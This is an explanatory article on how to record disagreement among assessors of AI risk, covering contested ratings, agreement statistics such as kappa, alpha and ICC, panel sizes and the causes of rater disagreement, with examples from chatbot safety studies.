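# Disagreement between assessors of AI risk: recording contested ratings without forcing a consensus

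## Risk ratings and four states that one number can hide

A risk rating is a judgement, on a fixed scale, of how likely a harm is, how severe it would be, or both. AI companies rate the models they release, outside reviewers check those ratings, and researchers survey experts about AI risks in general. People who rate the same AI risk often disagree, sometimes by the whole width of the scale. Whoever publishes the result must either show the disagreement or combine the ratings into one number.

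An assessor is the person, team or organisation that gives a rating. The item is the thing they rate, and the rubric is the written scale and instructions they are supposed to apply.

Ratings take several forms. The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks developers of the most advanced models to estimate both the probability and the severity of harm. They may give a single word ("moderate", "critical"), a pair of judgements (an unlikely event with a high impact), or numerical ranges. Some older industries set numerical limits. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites US aviation, where failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable. Developers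 of frontier AI (the most capable models) mostly use levels of capability instead. Once a model can do a certain thing, they must add safeguards, so capability serves as a proxy for a risk that nobody has calculated.

The reason is a shortage of data. Aviation engineers have decades of accident records, but new AI capabilities have no such history. Analysts therefore ask specialists for estimates, which *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends where records are sparse. Databases of AI incidents are of limited help because, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), they often show that something happened without showing which tools or capabilities the AI system used. Assessors also cannot easily check their ratings afterwards. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) lists four obstacles: the right answer may be unknowable, it may arrive years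 late, it may cost too much to establish, or an organisation may decline to collect or disclose it. The shortage is uneven, though. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds robust evidence for some harms, including those from AI-generated media.

### Replies, models and categories of risk

The smallest item that anyone rates is a single output. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI Safety Testing*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 chatbot replies to invented messages about mental health on eight scales from 1 to 5. Two scales covered the severity and likelihood of harm, and another covered how clearly a reply conveyed the limits of an AI adviser. On that last scale, one psychiatrist gave 170 replies a 4, and a colleague gave 163 of those replies a 2. The two ratings for each of those 163 replies average 3, a score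 that neither psychiatrist gave.

Assessors of a whole model usually ask whether it has reached a threshold, a level of risk or capability at which a policy requires some action. The EU chapter calls for developers to define measurable tiers, at least one of them beyond what the model has reached, and to leave a safety margin for errors in testing. A verdict can also be a phrase, and two assessors can give the same one while disagreeing about what supports it. In February 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported a "very low" risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report and accepted the rating, but it found Anthropic's evidence inadequate and relied partly on its own tests. METR would probably have disagreed with the rating on Anthropic's evidence alone.

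The third level is broad categories of risk. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts on 24 categories, with each expert rating the ones they knew about. For each category, the experts spread 100 points over five levels of severity, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5), based on how likely they thought each was over the next five years. In the scenario with no new safeguards, "dangerous capabilities" and "competitive dynamics" (companies or states racing one another) both averaged 3.49, but the experts gave the first a 21.5% chance of catastrophe and the second 16.6%. The margins of error overlap, so the difference may be due to chance, but a reader who saw only the averages would not know about it.

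### Four panels that report "3"

Suppose that four panels, each of five assessors, rate a risk on that same five-level severity scale. Each panel publishes the same result, "3".

| Panel | What the assessors think | State | Mean | Median | Variance between assessors | Average variance within an assessor's beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | All five say 3, with certainty | Agreed | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
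| B | They say 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, each with certainty | Contested | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| C | Each puts a 20% chance on every level | Shared uncertainty | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| D | One says 3, four do not answer | Not assessed | 3 | 3 | Cannot be measured | Unknown |

The mean is the sum of the ratings divided by their number, and the median is the middle rating when they are sorted. The variance measures spread and is the average squared distance of the ratings from the mean. In panel B the distances are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, so the squares add up to 10 and the variance is 10/5 = 2. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, about 1.4 here, and expresses the spread in points on the scale. For panel C, the table gives the mean and median of each assessor's own beliefs.

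The last two columns matter most because they separate panel B from panel C. *Probability judgments under ambiguity and conflict* (Smithson, 2015) makes the same distinction between ambiguity, which can come from a single source, and conflict, which requires at least two. One of Smithson's models measures ambiguity by the variance within each judge's estimates and conflict by the variance between the judges' averages. By these measures, the total of 2 is all conflict in panel B and all ambiguity in panel C.

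Publishing more than the average does not necessarily help. A chart of panel B's five answers gives each level a fifth of the total, and so does a chart of panel C's averaged beliefs. If the organiser instead allows each assessor in panel C only one number, and they report the mean of their beliefs, all five write down 3 and panel C looks exactly like panel A. To tell the three panels apart, a reader needs each assessor's answer and some sign of how sure that assessor was.

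Another problem with the "3" is that a scale from negligible to catastrophic is ordinal, so its levels have an order but the steps between them need not be equal. On the rubric that Saeri and colleagues used, level 3 means 1 to 99 casualties, level 4 runs up to a million deaths, and level 5 is anything above that. (The financial column has no level for a loss of $50 billion, which is too large for level 4 and too small for level 5.) The median uses only the order of the levels, but the mean and the variance treat every step as the same size, which is far from true when harm is counted in deaths. Panels A and C both have a published rating of 3, but panel A expects at most 99 casualties, while each assessor in panel C sees a one-in-five chance of more than a million deaths, which comes to over 200,000 deaths on average.

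### What each state means, and what to do next

A rating is **agreed** when the assessors answered the same question and their ratings lie within a stated margin. The margin has to be stated because reasonable choices can lead to different verdicts. In an example from Chen and colleagues, two reviewers score a document from 1 to 5, and a third reviewer joins if their scores differ by more than one point. If that rule applied to every pair in a panel with ratings of 2, 3, 3, 3 and 4, the panel would fail because its lowest and highest ratings are two points apart. Someone else might still count the panel as agreed, because all five ratings are within one point of the median.

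Panel A passes either way, but its five matching answers could still be wrong. Zarnowitz and Lambros (1992) point out in *Consensus and Uncertainty in Economic Prediction* that economic forecasters partly share the same public information and techniques, and that many observers suspect them of staying close to the prevailing view. Five AI assessors who all read the same test report may provide little more evidence than one. The useful next step is to find out what evidence they shared and check the rating against evidence they had not seen.

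**Contested** means that the assessors answered the same question and their ratings differ by more than the margin. One member of panel B considers the risk middling, another thinks it negligible and another expects a catastrophe, but a reader who saw only the "3" would suppose that the panel considers it middling. The members at the two extremes would both think a safety plan built for a 3 was a mistake. More testing may not bring them closer, at least until someone has asked each of them for their reasons, which can range from different readings of the rubric to different values. It also helps to check that they did answer the same question. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes an expert panel on AI-assisted cyberattacks in which one expert seems to have overlooked the baseline figure supplied for an estimate and gave a number three times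 lower.

In a state of **shared uncertainty**, the assessors hold similar beliefs and each is unsure of the answer. Panel C puts 40% of its belief on the two extremes of the scale, so its "3" is not a finding that the risk sits in the middle, though it looks like one. Discussion among the panel's members would probably achieve little unless one of them knows something the others don't. They need evidence about the item, such as further tests of the model or better records of incidents.

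The amount of disagreement between people is a poor guide to how unsure they are. Zarnowitz and Lambros compared the two using a quarterly survey of US economists from 1968 to 1981, which collected both single forecasts and probabilities from the same people. The spread between forecasters was generally smaller than the spread within each forecaster's own probabilities, especially for the near future, so using disagreement to measure uncertainty would have underestimated it. That evidence concerns inflation and national output, and the same ratio can't be assumed for AI risk. The cyberattack panel suggests that disagreement and uncertainty differ there too. Its organisers checked whether experts far from the group's view also gave wider ranges. The results suggested that some did, while others may have been consistently overconfident or underconfident.

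Real panels can be both divided and unsure, though none of the four panels is both. Such a panel's rating is contested, and its members' doubts should be recorded too.

A risk is **not assessed** when too few assessors gave an answer to say whether they agree. Panel D's "3" looks like a panel's view but came from one person. Whoever runs the panel should find more assessors and find out why four are missing. They may never have opened the form, or they may have read the question and decided that they could not answer it. Saeri and colleagues offered a "Don't know" option on some of their scales to record the second case.

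Blanks are easy to mishandle. When METR reviewed Anthropic's report, it found that the company's summary of a staff survey had counted a missing response as a negative one. METR also objected that the sample was small, and in a small sample a single response has more effect on the result.

A harder case arises when people rate a risk that does not fit the rubric. Saeri and colleagues asked experts about risks to the welfare of AI systems, but none of the ten kinds of harm in their rubric directly included harm to AI systems. The experts gave low ratings, and several explained that they were unsure how to apply the scale. The researchers left the category out of their main charts and warned against reading the low ratings as a judgement that the risk is unimportant. There were plenty of ratings, but it is doubtful that enough of the experts were answering the same question, so "not assessed"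 seems the fairest label.

These distinctions affect what readers do with a rating, and readers who see only a midpoint cannot act on them. Benjamin and Budescu (2018), in *The Role of Type and Source of Uncertainty*, showed 130 students pairs of expert forecasts of sea-level rise. In one pair, one expert forecast 10 inches and the other 40. In another, both gave a range of 10 to 40. The midpoint was 25 inches each time, yet the students rated the contradictory forecasts less favourably. Insurers also responded to the difference in an earlier experiment that Benjamin and Budescu describe, but the direction varied with the type of risk. They tended to charge more for catastrophic risks such as floods when two modelling firms disagreed, and more for house fires when the firms agreed on a vague range.

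### Contested does not mean unanswerable

A rating is "contested" when assessors disagree about it, whether or not the item has a correct rating. If panel B's risk does have one true level, then one member is right and four are wrong, and later evidence might show which. A rating that all the assessors agree on can also be wrong.

Evidence could settle some disagreements but perhaps not others, a distinction Saeri and colleagues make about their own results. Their experts disagreed about which groups AI risks expose to harm, which is largely a factual matter, and about who should bear responsibility for those risks, which depends largely on values. The psychiatrists in the chatbot study doubted that their task had a checkable answer. "There's no blood test for a good response," one of them told Jafari and colleagues. They may well be right about replies to a person in distress, but that claim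 needs its own argument, because a spread of ratings from 1 to 5 would look the same whether or not a right answer existed.

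## Statistics that measure agreement between assessors

When several assessors rate many items, researchers usually use an agreement coefficient to summarise how consistent the ratings are. This is a single number that equals 1 when all the ratings match. Psychologists and content analysts (who sort texts into categories) developed the common coefficients, and AI researchers have adopted them.

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items on which two assessors give the same rating. However, some matches happen by chance. Two people who tossed coins to choose between "low" and "high" would match on about half of the items, and two who picked at random from three levels would match on about a third. As Artstein and Poesio (2008) explain in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, raw agreement figures from different studies therefore can't be compared until they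 are corrected for chance.

### Four coefficients

Cohen's kappa makes that correction for two assessors who sort the same items into categories:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two assessors would agree if each used the categories as often as they did, but assigned them at random. The denominator of kappa is the greatest possible improvement on chance, and kappa is the share of that improvement that the assessors achieved. Suppose that assessors A and B sort 100 chatbot replies into three levels of risk.

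| | B: low | B: medium | B: high | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: low | 40 | 8 | 2 | 50 |
| A: medium | 8 | 18 | 4 | 30 |
| A: high | 2 | 4 | 14 | 20 |
| Total | 50 | 30 | 20 | 100 |

The assessors give the same rating to 40 + 18 + 14 = 72 of the 100 replies. Chance agreement is 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38, so kappa is (0.72 − 0.38)/(1 − 0.38), or about 0.55.

In that calculation a clash between "low" and "high" counts no more than one between "low" and "medium". Weighted kappa gives each kind of disagreement its own weight:

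weighted kappa = 1 − (observed weighted disagreement / chance weighted disagreement)

A common choice of weight is the squared distance between the levels, which is 1 for neighbours and 4 for "low" against "high". The 24 small disagreements and 4 large ones then add up to 40, or 0.40 per reply, compared with 1.22 expected by chance, so weighted kappa is 0.67. With the unsquared distances of 1 and 2, it is 0.61. The ratings are the same in all three calculations, so a reported value means little unless the weights are also given.

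Krippendorff's alpha has the same form:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Observed disagreement is the average squared difference between ratings of the same item. Expected disagreement is the average squared difference between any two ratings in the data, regardless of item or assessor. Alpha works with any number of assessors and with missing ratings, and users can define "difference" to suit names, ranks or quantities. In *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (2011), Krippendorff works through an example with four observers and twelve items. Alpha is 0.743 if the values are treated only as names, 0.815 if they are treated as ranks, and 0.849 if they are treated as numbers with equal steps between them.

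Seven of the 48 possible ratings in that example are missing. One item has only one rating, and the calculation leaves it out because there is no other rating to compare it with. A dataset can therefore have a high alpha even though some items are effectively not assessed.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is for numerical ratings, normally from a full grid in which every assessor has rated every item. It splits the variance of the ratings into three parts:

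ICC = variance between items / (variance between items + variance between assessors + remaining variance)

Variance between assessors arises because some people are stricter than others across the board. The intraclass correlation ICC(2,1) describes the reliability of a single assessor drawn from a larger pool. For the three psychiatrists who rated chatbot replies, it was 0.269, so differences between the replies accounted for only about 27% of the variance in their ratings.

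A kappa or alpha of zero means that the assessors agreed no more than they would have by chance, and a negative value means that they agreed less. An ICC of zero means that none of the variance came from the items. A difference in strictness is enough to produce a negative value, so a negative value doesn't necessarily mean that the assessors ranked the items in opposite orders. For example, if one assessor scores four replies 4, 5, 4 and 5, and another scores them 2, 3, 2 and 3, they agree completely about which replies are better. But the two ratings of each reply differ by 2 points, which is 4 when squared, while the average squared difference between any two of the eight ratings is 2.86. Alpha is therefore 1 − 4/2.86 = −0.40.

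The ICC for the same eight ratings is positive, at 0.14, because the sample variance (which divides by one less than the number of values) is 0.33 between replies and 2 between assessors. A version of the ICC that ignores differences in strictness would be 1. Something similar probably happened on the psychiatrists' scale for how clearly a reply conveyed the limits of an AI adviser. Jafari and colleagues found an alpha of −0.203 but an ICC of 0.087 on that scale, and the averages of the strictest and most lenient assessors were 1.69 points apart.

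### When high-risk items are rare

Suppose two assessors rate 100 replies from a fairly safe model as "low" or "high". Both say "low" on 90 of them, and each says "high" on a different 5. Raw agreement is high, at 0.90, but each assessor said "low" 95% of the time, so chance agreement is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.905)/(1 − 0.905), or about −0.05.

The cause is the shortage of high-risk items. If the assessors had both said "low" on 45 replies and "high" on another 45, with the same ten disagreements, raw agreement would still be 0.90, but chance agreement would be 0.50 and kappa 0.80. The shortage also makes kappa very sensitive to a few items. If both assessors had called five of their shared "low" replies "high" instead, raw agreement would stay at 0.90, but kappa would rise from −0.05 to 0.44. If both assessors say "low" every time, kappa is zero divided by zero,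 which is undefined.

Statisticians disagree about whether this is a fault. In *Large sample variance of Fleiss generalized kappa*, Gwet lists among kappa's "well-documented deficiencies" that it can be unduly low when assessors agree almost perfectly. Gwet's alternative, AC1, introduced in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (2008), keeps the form of kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. With two categories, the new estimate is 2p(1 − p), where p is the average share of items that the assessors call "high". Here that comes to 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095 instead of 0.905, and AC1 is (0.90 − 0.095)/(1 − 0.095) = 0.89. AC1 is based on the idea that assessors guess only on difficult items, so most of their matches on an easy category are not due to chance.

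Artstein and Poesio think the low kappa is justified. Assessors are reliable only if they can tell the categories apart, but someone who labelled 95% of the replies "low" without reading them would also match a colleague most of the time. Artstein and Poesio show that when one category is rare, kappa is roughly the share of one assessor's items in that category that the other assessor also put there, which is zero in the example.

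For AI risk, kappa is usually more useful, because the few high-risk replies are the ones a safety team has to act on. An AC1 of 0.89 describes the whole set fairly, but it would mislead anyone who wanted to know whether these assessors can recognise a dangerous reply. The simplest remedy is to publish the counts, which would show that ten replies were rated "high" by at least one assessor and none by both.

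A larger sample also helps, though it may have to be much larger. Krippendorff recommends, as Artstein and Poesio report, that every category be common enough to produce at least five matches by chance. If each assessor rates 5% of replies "high", chance produces an average of one match on "high" per 400 replies, so the test would need 2,000 replies to reach five. A team that can't rate that many could add replies it expects to be dangerous, but the coefficient would then describe the enriched set rather than the model's ordinary output.

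### Where 0.40, 0.67 and 0.80 come from

Researchers usually judge whether a coefficient of, say, 0.5 is good by using conventions from other fields. The best-known scale in medicine comes from Landis and Koch, who in 1977 called values between about 0.4 and 0.6 "moderate" and those between 0.6 and 0.8 "substantial", without offering evidence for the boundaries. Medical researchers generally treat anything above 0.4 as adequate. Under Cicchetti's guidelines for the ICC, which Jafari and colleagues used, values below 0.40 are "poor", those from 0.40 to 0.59 are "fair", and "excellent" starts at 0.75.

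The other two cut-offs come from content analysis. In 1980 Krippendorff suggested 0.8 as the threshold for good reliability and allowed tentative conclusions from values between 0.67 and 0.8. Computational linguists adopted both numbers after an influential 1996 article by Carletta. Artstein and Poesio, who call the choice of an adequate level "little more than a black art", report that Krippendorff had described the 0.67 boundary in "highly tentative and cautious" terms and by 2004 considered even 0.8 "a pretty low standard".

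A medical researcher would thus call a coefficient of 0.5 moderate, while a content analyst would consider it too low to use. None of these cut-offs was designed with AI risk in mind, and none accounts for the consequences of a wrong rating. Noisy ratings may be good enough for comparing two drafts of a chatbot's greeting, but they are much less suitable for deciding whether to release a model.

Whatever the cut-off, an agreement coefficient can show whether other people would reproduce the ratings only if the assessors worked independently. Krippendorff recommends using at least three assessors, chosen by stated criteria and following written instructions fixed in advance. If they discuss hard cases or settle them by majority vote before recording their ratings, the coefficient will be higher, but it can no longer show whether a different group would have reached the same answers.

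### What averaging does to reliability

An average of several ratings is more reliable than a single rating, and the Spearman-Brown formula gives the size of the gain:

reliability of an average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the reliability of one assessor and k is the number of assessors. For the psychiatrists, r is 0.269 and k is 3, which gives 0.807/1.538 = 0.525, as Jafari and colleagues report for the average of all three. This raises the reliability from "poor" to "fair" on Cicchetti's scale. The average of eleven such assessors would reach 0.80 without any of them changing their ratings.

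The formula works because part of each rating comes from the item and part from the assessor, and the assessors' parts tend to cancel out in an average. The result measures repeatability, or how closely the panel's averages would match those of another panel from the same pool rating the same items.

An average rating can be repeatable even when assessors disagree on principle. Suppose a chatbot explains to a drug user how to lower the risk of an overdose. Half of all qualified assessors think this encourages drug use and rate the reply 4 for harm, while the other half think it saves lives and rate it 2. Large panels will all report an average close to 3. Adding assessors measures this midpoint more precisely, with the typical error falling from 0.58 points with three assessors to 0.1 with a hundred, but every individual rating is still a full point away from 3. The average is also repeatable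 only if the panels have a similar mix of assessors, since a panel recruited entirely from the second camp would report a 2.

### Finding the contested items

An agreement coefficient for a whole dataset can't show which items are contested. Kappa depends only on the counts in a table like the one above, so it is the same whether the disputed replies are bad jokes or instructions for making a weapon. The coefficient can also be high when a few items are badly contested, if thousands of others are easy.

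Alpha is uninformative when there is only one item. All the ratings then belong to that item, so observed and expected disagreement are equal and alpha is 0. Alpha is therefore 0 for panel B, whose members answered 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and would also be 0 for a panel that answered 3, 3, 3, 3 and 4. If all five answers match, alpha is undefined. This problem often affects verdicts on whole models, where a few assessors rate a single model.

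Measures of spread for each item avoid the problem. The range is the highest rating minus the lowest. The mean absolute deviation is the average distance of the ratings from their mean. Entropy measures how evenly the assessors are spread over the levels. In bits, it is the sum of −p × log₂(p) over the levels, where p is the share of assessors who chose each level. A fourth measure, which goes back to Fleiss in 1971, is the share of pairs of assessors whose ratings match. The table applies all four to panels of five.

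| Ratings | Range | Mean absolute deviation | Entropy (bits) | Matching pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 3, 3, 3, 4, 4 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.97 | 40% |
| 1, 1, 1, 5, 5 | 4 | 1.92 | 0.97 | 40% |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 5 | 4 | 1.28 | 0.72 | 60% |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 4 | 1.20 | 2.32 | 0% |

Each measure fails to distinguish some kinds of disagreement. The range is 4 for each of the last three panels, although one is split into two camps, another has a lone dissenter and the third has five different answers. Entropy and matching pairs ignore distance, so they can't separate a mild split between 3 and 4 from an extreme one between 1 and 5. The mean absolute deviation separates those two splits, but it is almost the same for the panel with the lone dissenter as for the panel with five different answers.

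For a single verdict, printing the five ratings is easier and takes less room than printing the statistics. With thousands of items, the statistics are useful for sorting. A team can set a limit, such as a range of 1, and read every item that exceeds it. The range tends to widen as more people join a panel, though, so it is fair to compare ranges only between items with the same number of ratings.

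### More items or more assessors

Small panels can miss a disagreement. If one in five qualified assessors would call a reply dangerous, a random panel of three has a 51% chance of including nobody who holds that view. The chance is 33% with five assessors and 11% with ten. Larger panels cost more per item, so a team with a fixed budget has to rate fewer items.

Pandita, Korn and colleagues at Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology studied this trade-off in *Forest vs Tree* (2025). They fitted statistical distributions to collections of real ratings, including 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people had rated for safety (the DICES dataset) and 107,620 social media comments rated for toxicity. They then used these distributions to simulate a human panel and two AI models. Model A drew its answers from the same distribution as the humans, while model B's distribution was slightly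 distorted, so a good test should find that A is closer to the humans.

The researchers varied the total number of ratings from 100 to 50,000 and the number of assessors per item from 1 to 500. They looked for the smallest total number of ratings at which the test found a difference between the models with a p-value of 0.05 or less. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the models were equally good. The result depended on whether they scored the models by accuracy, which compares a model's most common answer with the panel's, or by total variation, which compares the full spread of answers.

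| Dataset | Accuracy: smallest budget | Accuracy: assessors per item | Total variation: smallest budget | Total variation: assessors per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| DICES (chatbot safety) | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| D3code (offensiveness) | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Job tweets, point of view | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Job tweets, job transitions | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

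For accuracy, it was usually best to have one or two assessors per item and spend the money on more items. For total variation, the best number of assessors per item was between 40 and 240. On every dataset, 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough for at least one way of scoring. Korn and Welty conclude in Google's summary of the work, *Building better AI benchmarks* (2026), that the usual one to five assessors per item are often too few, and that reliable results often require more than ten.

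Those small rating budgets cover very few items. On DICES, 500 ratings at 80 per conversation cover about six conversations. Six may be enough to detect a distortion that the simulator spreads over all the items, but that is too few to represent the many ways a chatbot can cause harm. The study measured how well a test separates two models, which is a different task from finding contested items. Pandita and colleagues also tried only one kind of distortion and had no funding to check the results by collecting new ratings.

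Other studies disagree on whether to collect more ratings per item or rate more items. On seven datasets, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) also found that as many as 100 ratings per item could make results more reproducible at a fixed cost. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) recommends more items instead, because rankings were more stable when one person rated each document in a full set than when two people rated each document in half the set. The two findings may be compatible, since a second rating per item may add little even where a hundred would help. The ranking comparison stopped at two ratings per item, and in the Google simulations, when the models differed only slightly, total variation became less reliable as the number of assessors rose to ten and improved only after that.

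The Google simulations also treated every rating as independent, although the same person rates many items and is similarly strict with each. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) corrected for this in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* by resampling real assessors along with their rating habits. For the toxicity comments, where the same people had rated batches of 20, the smallest budget for accuracy rose from 500 ratings to 2,500. For the chatbot conversations, a score based on the average difference between the spreads of answers still needed 1,000 ratings, but the best number of assessors per conversation rose from 40 to 100.

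## Why assessors of the same AI risk disagree

Suppose two assessors read the same chatbot reply, and one rates its risk 2 while the other rates it 4. The same two-point gap can have several causes, and what would help depends on the cause. One assessor may have made a mistake, such as misreading the reply. An ambiguous rubric may have led them to apply different definitions. They may have different evidence about the harm. One may rate everything more strictly. Or they may expect the same outcome but disagree about how bad it would be because they hold different values.

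| Cause | Test that would reveal it | What could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Slips | Repeat some items later, and mix in items with an obvious answer | Training and quality checks; extra ratings help to average out random slips |
| Ambiguous rubric | Split the question into narrower ones and see where the answers part | A clearer rubric, then training on it |
| Different evidence | Give everyone the same file and ask for a second rating | Discussion, if someone on the panel has the evidence; new data, if nobody has |
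| Different strictness | Have assessors rate many of the same items and look for a steady gap | Training on worked examples, or a statistical correction |
| Different values | Fix the consequences ("assume this happens") and see whether the ratings still differ | Not data or training; discussion sometimes changes minds, but often only clarifies the difference |

Two assessors' ratings of the same risk can differ for several reasons at once. It makes sense to check for a difference in values last, because an unnoticed misunderstanding can easily look like one.

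### Slips and ambiguous rubrics

If assessors disagree because of random slips, they should also disagree with themselves when they repeat a rating. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this on four AI models that rated chatbot conversations involving suicide risk. When the same model rated the conversations five times, its ratings barely changed (alpha was between 0.92 and 0.98). Agreement between different models was lower, at 0.78, so random variation explains only a small part of their disagreement.

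Asking an assessor to rate the same item again won't expose a misunderstanding, since they will probably make the same mistake. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) found a misunderstanding among assessors of the DICES chatbot conversations. The assessors were supposed to judge the chatbot's reply, but some labelled a conversation unsafe because the user had written something harmful, even when the chatbot responded safely. A few practice items pairing a harmful request with a plain refusal would probably have caught this early.

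The researchers found the pattern without interviewing anyone. For each assessor, they fitted a short list of rules that predicted which conversations the assessor would call unsafe, then compared it with rules fitted to safety experts' labels. As a check, they told one AI assessor to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe, and the method identified the difference. The rules are approximate and matched between 71% and 83% of the labels that five AI models gave. Interviews are also imperfect, because people often can't accurately report how they reached a decision.

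Other assessors in the same dataset called a reply unsafe when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, or when it asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts had labelled these replies safe. The written policy didn't clearly cover either case, so Oesterling and colleagues blame the policy's wording and recommend clarifying it.

That remedy is not entirely neutral, since whoever adds the missing line has to decide whether changing the subject is good enough. The researchers' comparison of age groups includes another example of this behaviour, in which a user insisted that the Earth is flat and the chatbot answered kindly and moved on to Mount Everest. Millennials tended to consider this unsafe, while older assessors were more likely to accept it, and this time the researchers treat the difference as one of values. It could also be a result of ambiguity, and the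 researchers acknowledge that the boundary between ambiguity and values is blurry.

### Different evidence and different forecasts

Assessors of whole models often have different evidence. For example, METR relied partly on its own tests when it accepted Anthropic's "very low" rating. If one side has seen a test result that the other hasn't, sharing it may be enough to reconcile their ratings. Sharing results is less likely to resolve disagreements about broad categories of risk.

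In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) studied what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI in episodes released from 2018 to 2026. They used several language models to break each guest's argument into five types of premises: current facts, forecasts, beliefs about cause and effect, definitions and values. They then paired optimists with pessimists and looked for contradictions between their arguments, setting aside any that followed from another.

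On existential risk (threats such as human extinction), 40% of these root disagreements concerned cause and effect, 26% forecasts, 19% current facts and 11% values. Yann LeCun, an optimistic AI researcher, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimistic computer scientist, both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a failure. On jobs, 48% of the root disagreements concerned forecasts.

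In arguments about AI companions, values were behind about a third of the disagreements, and some speakers disagreed about what counts as a genuine relationship. The sample was too small to show that values and definitions mattered more than their share of the premises would predict. The models found incompatible conclusions in only 26% of the optimist-pessimist pairs on companionship, compared with 82% of those on existential risk. If both sides rated "the risk from AI companions" in a survey, many of the differences in their ratings would come from interpreting the question differently.

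Podcast guests may not give all their reasons, and they were not applying a rubric as a panel would. Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of 200 extracted arguments, but that check did not cover the later sorting of disagreements by type. Still, the results suggest that a shared file of evidence would do little to reduce disagreement among assessors who already accept most of the same facts. Experiments could narrow some disagreements about cause and effect, while disagreements about forecasts may last until events settle them. Discussion alone may not be enough. Koçak and colleagues cite an earlier project in which opposing experts barely converged after months of structured discussion.

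### Measuring strictness with a Rasch model

Suppose one assessor gives a batch of replies an average quality score of 2, and another gives a different batch an average of 4. The first assessor may be stricter, or may have been given worse replies. If both also rate the same ten replies, and the first still scores them two points lower, the gap is probably due to strictness.

A many-facet Rasch model extends this reasoning to large panels where nobody rates everything. It assumes that four things determine whether a reply gets one score or the next one up:

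log(chance of score k / chance of score k − 1) = quality of the reply − difficulty of the criterion − strictness of the assessor − difficulty of the step up to k

Suppose a reply has quality 1, and the difficulties of the criterion and of the step from 3 to 4 are both zero. For a lenient assessor with a strictness of −1, the right-hand side is 2, so the odds of a 4 over a 3 are e², or about 7.4 to 1. If those are the only options, the probability of a 4 is 88%. For a strict assessor at +1, the right-hand side is 0 and the probability is 50%. Nobody knows these quantities in advance, so software estimates them by finding the values that best fit all the ratings together. This works only if the assessors rated some of the same items, or are linked through colleagues who rated some of each person's items.

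In *Systematic Comparison of Two Approaches for Evaluating and Using Rater-Mediated Performance Assessments*, Niu, Bradley and colleagues applied the model to 36,400 safety ratings from the DICES conversations. The model revealed differences in assessors' strictness and problems with how the scale's levels worked, both of which agreement coefficients may miss.

Correcting for how strictly each assessor rates can change which AI system ranks first. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) reanalysed 6,312 ratings that 15 people had given to news summaries. In the raw averages, T5 ranked highest among the AI systems. After the correction, two systems trained on human feedback ranked above both T5 and the summaries written by people. Strict assessors had scored one of those two systems. The new ranking is tentative because the researchers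 fitted a separate statistical model to each system, and a combined model that could have put all the systems on one scale did not work.

The basic model gives each assessor one fixed level of strictness. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) points out that assessors can be stricter with some subjects than with others, and that their strictness can change over time or in response to the item they have just seen. The meaning of "severe" also depends on the direction of the scale. On the hate-speech scale in *Rating the Raters* (2026), "severe" assessors are slow to call a comment hateful, and most people would call them lenient.

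A Rasch model also doesn't show whether a strict assessor is wrong. It measures strictness relative to the rest of the panel, so the results look normal even if everyone is too lenient. And if one assessor gives low scores because of a considered belief about what chatbots owe their users, correcting for strictness removes the effect of that belief along with the effect of any carelessness.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

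Jafari and colleagues' study of three psychiatrists is a good test of how far these causes can be told apart. The researchers wrote 90 messages from imaginary users, varying how serious the problem was and how openly the user described it, and collected replies from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2. The psychiatrists spent 90 minutes reviewing the rubric together, practising on examples and discussing their differences. Each then rated all 360 replies alone, without knowing which model had written them. They rated correctness, relevance, active listening, empathy, practical usefulness, the severity and likelihood of harm, and "boundaries", a scale covering the limits of an AI adviser.

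Agreement was poor on all eight scales. The intraclass correlation (ICC) for a single psychiatrist ranged from 0.087 for boundaries to 0.295 for active listening, and was 0.186 for severity of harm and 0.161 for its likelihood. Ratings of severity and likelihood had a correlation of 0.914, so the two scales are closer to one rating of harm than two.

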